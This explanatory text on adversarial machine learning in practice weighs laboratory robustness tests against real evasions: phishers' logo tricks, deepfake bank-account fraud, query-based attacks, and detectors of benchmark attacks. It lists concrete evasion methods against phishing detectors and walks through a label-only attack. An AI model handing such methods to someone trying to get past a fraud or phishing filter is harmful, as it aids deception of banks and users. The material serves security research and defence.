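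In most robustness papers, the attacker receives a random test input and may change it only within a small ℓp budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would attack a real system under those rules. They sorted attackers by what they can submit:

- a given input with a change that nobody can notice;
- a given input with any change that preserves its content, such as a pirated boxing match that the pirate has cropped to get past a copyright filter;
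- any input that looks genuine to a person, such as a disguised face at a guarded entrance;
- any input that does a particular job, such as spam that delivers an advertisement;
- any input at all, such as a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone.

They found convincing examples of every kind except the first, which is closest to the standard test. An attacker may prefer a subtle change but rarely needs one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

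To show how much the rules matter, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image in a random direction and tried again if the network still answered correctly, needed a median of six tries. Mądry and colleagues had never claimed that the network would resist such changes, and Carlini and colleagues would not count either result as breaking the defence, because an attack must stay within the threat model stated for the defence. However, a person trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter has no reason to stay within that threat model.

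The simplest attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a model has a 5% error rate on clean inputs, this takes 20 attempts on average. If adversarial training raises that rate to 15%, it takes about seven, so a defence that improves the robustness score can make this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper and one of the inventors of FGSM, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM picks a single point near each image, and most undefended models are very likely to misclassify that point.

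He suggested weighing the two kinds of accuracy by how often attackers appear. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by a points and raises accuracy under attack by b points, it reduces the total number of errors when the share of inputs that come from attackers is larger than

a / (a + b)

With a loss of 3 points and a gain of 40, the threshold is 3/43, or about 7%. For one published defence, Gilmer and colleagues give a threshold of 7.1%. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which few security teams would accept. The gain also applies only if attackers use the kind of attack in the test.

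### What phishers did to a commercial detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

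They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. The researchers inspected about 4,600 of these by eye until they had 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the others looked unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo. The table shows the methods they found on the 100 pages, some of which used more than one.

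| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlaid or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these methods requires knowledge of the model. Phishers have used some of them for decades to defeat software that reads text in images. A test with FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner would not have predicted them, because deleting or replacing a logo changes the image far more than a small limit on pixel changes allows.

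Although the study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, it is weak evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, for two reasons. First, a finished page isn't enough to tell for certain how its maker designed it, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged when they presented the work in 2023. Second, the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would exclude any page from a gradient attack that made the detector confident the page was harmless.

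*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tricks in a larger study. The researchers ran seven detectors on about 451,000 phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo or login form, and one wrote "facebook" in capitals and a different font. When the researchers altered logos themselves, both visible and gradient-based changes badly weakened the detectors that rely on logos, and the gradient-based changes also transferred between detectors. Small pixel changes would therefore have worked against these systems, but phishers already had easier ways to evade them.

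To succeed, a phishing page must get past the detector and then deceive a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people pages that a commercial detector had failed to block, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others as fake. Counting every missed page as a successful attack would therefore overstate the harm.

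People also catch attacks that every automated layer misses. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examined messages from five companies over ten months. Every message had passed the company's security systems and was then reported by its recipient.

### Two identity frauds from 2026

In June 2026 a 34-year-old man received a two-and-a-half-year prison sentence for opening 47 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. He submitted manipulated photographs that the bank's identity check accepted as genuine, according to Drimble's news report *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026). Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) adds that he opened accounts for months and that criminals used some of them for fraud in which callers pose as bank staff.

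Two months later, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man who allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which let the holder legally sign documents online. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes how he allegedly used face-changing software during live video checks, along with forged documents and a lighting rig that imitated their security features. The software failed for a moment and showed his real face to the camera. Since 38 is the number of attempts, it doesn't show how often the method worked.

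Neither account mentions access to a model's parameters or gradients. The men needed to know what the check asked for and what a convincing answer looked like. They replaced or altered whole faces, with no limit on how many pixels changed.

A robustness score for the face-matching model would probably not have been useful in either case. Such a model decides whether two pictures show the same person, and a good fake shows the victim's face, so even a matcher that resisted every small pixel change would accept it. The weak point was the check that the picture came from a live, genuine person. The three attacks would test that check only if somebody ran them on the model that performs it. Even then, they would start from a known fake and look for small changes that made it pass, whereas a better face-swapping program produces a new fake from scratch.

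### What companies fear

Surveys suggest that few companies see adversarial examples as a pressing problem. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies that Apruzzese and colleagues summarise, most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on their models and worried mainly about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reports that only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to making models robust. In a 2022 interview study, about a third of the developers said they felt insecure about attacks on machine learning, but most lacked the understanding to protect their systems. In another 2022 study, researchers used "Why do so?" to sum up practitioners' typical answer about defences.

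These answers measure companies' attention and preparation, not their losses. A company that has never looked for adversarial examples is unlikely to report any, so the surveys and the incident database can both miss attacks. The surveys date from 2020 to 2022, before most companies had put language models into their products. In 2020 the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, but the eight search results in the incident database don't support that forecast.

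Some companies have considered the threat and given it low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that many simpler attacks already got past detectors, so there was little reason to deal with adversarial examples first. He also pointed out that computing one is easy for an attacker, but building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern is hard.

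Academic research has focused more on images than on areas where criminals have an obvious motive. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system.

### Attacks that need only the model's answers

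An outsider who wants a more systematic method than guessing can use a query-based attack, sending inputs to the target and using the answers to choose the next input. This requires neither gradients nor a surrogate.

If the target returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing scores at nearby points, as with the rounded two-pixel classifier. Estimating one gradient takes three queries for two pixels and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Practical attacks need fewer queries because they change many values at once, or make random changes and keep the ones that help, as Square Attack, a part of AutoAttack, does.

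A label alone is also enough. On the linear two-pixel classifier, the attacker starts from any input that the model already puts in class B, such as (0.2, 0.9), and repeatedly halves the distance to the original input, (0.6, 0.5):

1. (0.2, 0.9) is in class B.
2. The midpoint between it and the original, (0.4, 0.7), is also in class B.
3. The next midpoint, (0.5, 0.6), is in class A, so the boundary lies between the last two points.
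4. The midpoint of those two, (0.45, 0.65), is in class B.

After four queries, the attacker has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.212 from the original, and the minimum is 0.2. This starting point happens to lie in a good direction. From a worse starting point, the attack would then try small moves along the boundary and keep those that bring it closer to the original.

The same idea works on files. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to attack its target, but notes that a real adversary could instead try random changes and keep the best one at each step.

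In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, each of which returned the probability that a page was phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed the four teams that succeeded with every page against every detector. The teams used 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The rules broke ties by query count, so the team with 320 queries won. But its two members finished on the last of the 42 days, while the person who used 608 queries finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but they also used detailed knowledge of web pages to save queries. The team with almost 10,000 queries probably automated the job with little human effort. Query counts are therefore a poor measure of an attacker's effort, although most attack papers use them. Only three of the 88 papers gave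 any cost in money.

### How a service can limit queries

The number of queries matters most when a service punishes suspicious ones. If each query has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account banned, an attack that needs six queries finishes without a ban 94% of the time. An attack that needs 320 queries does so 4% of the time, and one that needs 5,000 would almost never do so.

Limits of this kind depend on accounts being hard to obtain. The Spanish suspect allegedly had more than 320 phone lines, many of them registered under stolen identities. Someone who could open an account with each line could make 5,000 queries with fewer than 16 per account. The service would then have to recognise that the queries were part of the same attack.

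Facebook's defence against spam, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity, which stops attackers from sending many queries in a short time.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for accounts that behave differently from ordinary users.
4. The fourth examines the content itself, and this is where the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack do most of their work.

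A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Both problems make the feedback unreliable for a query-based attack, which depends on it. The account, which comes partly from a Meta employee who co-wrote the paper, gives no failure rates, so it explains why an attack might fail but not how often. If each of the first three layers independently stopped half of all attempts, an attack that fooled the content classifier 90% of the time would get through about 11% of the time (0.5³ × 0.9).

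Some systems reveal almost none of their outputs to outsiders. To learn whether the commercial phishing detector had caught a page, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders have neither the model nor a way to query it, and because the features constrain one another. An outsider may be able to do far less against such systems than an accuracy of zero under PGD suggests.

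The same paper considers blind changes, which use no knowledge of the model and no queries, to be the most practical attack on these detectors. Keeping the model secret or limiting queries does not stop them, and a defence that only interferes with gradients would not either. *USENIX24 Supplementary Materials* tested such a defence on a phishing detector by replacing its smooth internal functions with stepped ones. This kind of defence can raise a model's score on FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but most pages with visibly altered logos still evaded the detector.

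### Are benchmark attacks too easy to detect?

Another objection to laboratory scores is that the attacks leave obvious traces. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, call AutoAttack "unrealistically strong" at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because nearly all the images it has altered can be caught by a simple detector.

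The detector applies a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, and passes the result to a random forest that labels the image as clean or attacked. The attacks targeted undefended networks, and an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. The table gives success rates in per cent for the version of the detector that uses only the image.

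| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| PGD | 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| AutoAttack | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepFool | 53.3 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.7 | 10.3 | 48.3 | 46.0 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 95% of images when there was no detector. Adding the detector made the attacks that use their whole ℓ∞ budget fail almost always, but DeepFool, and usually Carlini-Wagner, still succeeded about half the time. Small changes are therefore useful to an attacker when the defender checks for tampering, which partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about them.

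The detector also raises false alarms. If the test sets held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, Lorenz and colleagues' figures imply that the detector, when set up to catch AutoAttack, flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 34% of clean ImageNet images at 32 × 32 pixels. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 8% means about 800 false alarms for every attack. A version that also reads the network's internal signals flagged only about 0.3% of clean ImageNet images at that size, but still flagged about 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

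The main weakness of the argument is that none of the attacks tried to avoid the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated many published detectors with attacks designed for them, and the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 failed against one too. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They add that Carlini and Wagner, who included such an attacker in their 2017 work only to show how weak some detectors were, regret that others cite it in support of the practice.

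That position may be too strict for a company facing criminals who run published code without modifying it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must move first, because any fixed method produces a recognisable kind of input. A detector can be worth having until attackers adapt. This doesn't make AutoAttack a bad benchmark, since it is meant to find errors within a budget, whether or not somebody could spot the attack.

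### The case for testing with full access

Carlini and colleagues argue for testing a model as though attackers had its parameters, even if outsiders rarely do. They say a defence may keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A password-like random key can meet both conditions, but a trained model usually meets neither, because replacing it means training another and an attacker can learn enough from its answers to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues imitated Amazon's digit classifier this way.

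Attackers often don't need queries because they can get the model itself. A 2021 study cited by Apruzzese and colleagues found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all, so anyone who installed one of these apps could copy its model. Other developers deliberately publish their systems, as the makers of the driving software OpenPilot do. For models like these, a white-box test gives the tester the same access that every attacker has.

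AI tools also weaken Berlin's argument about engineering costs. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* broke many published defences for a few dollars each. But they had access to each defended model and its code, so this kind of automation helps attackers most against systems that are open or have leaked.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they want companies to estimate how likely an attack is from the attacker's costs and rewards, multiply that by the damage, and pay for a defence only if the risk justifies it. By that reasoning, an open model that protects something valuable needs a strong white-box test. If a phishing detector misses pages without logos, fixing that flaw is more urgent than white-box testing, because attackers have little reason to compute gradients while leaving out the logo still works.
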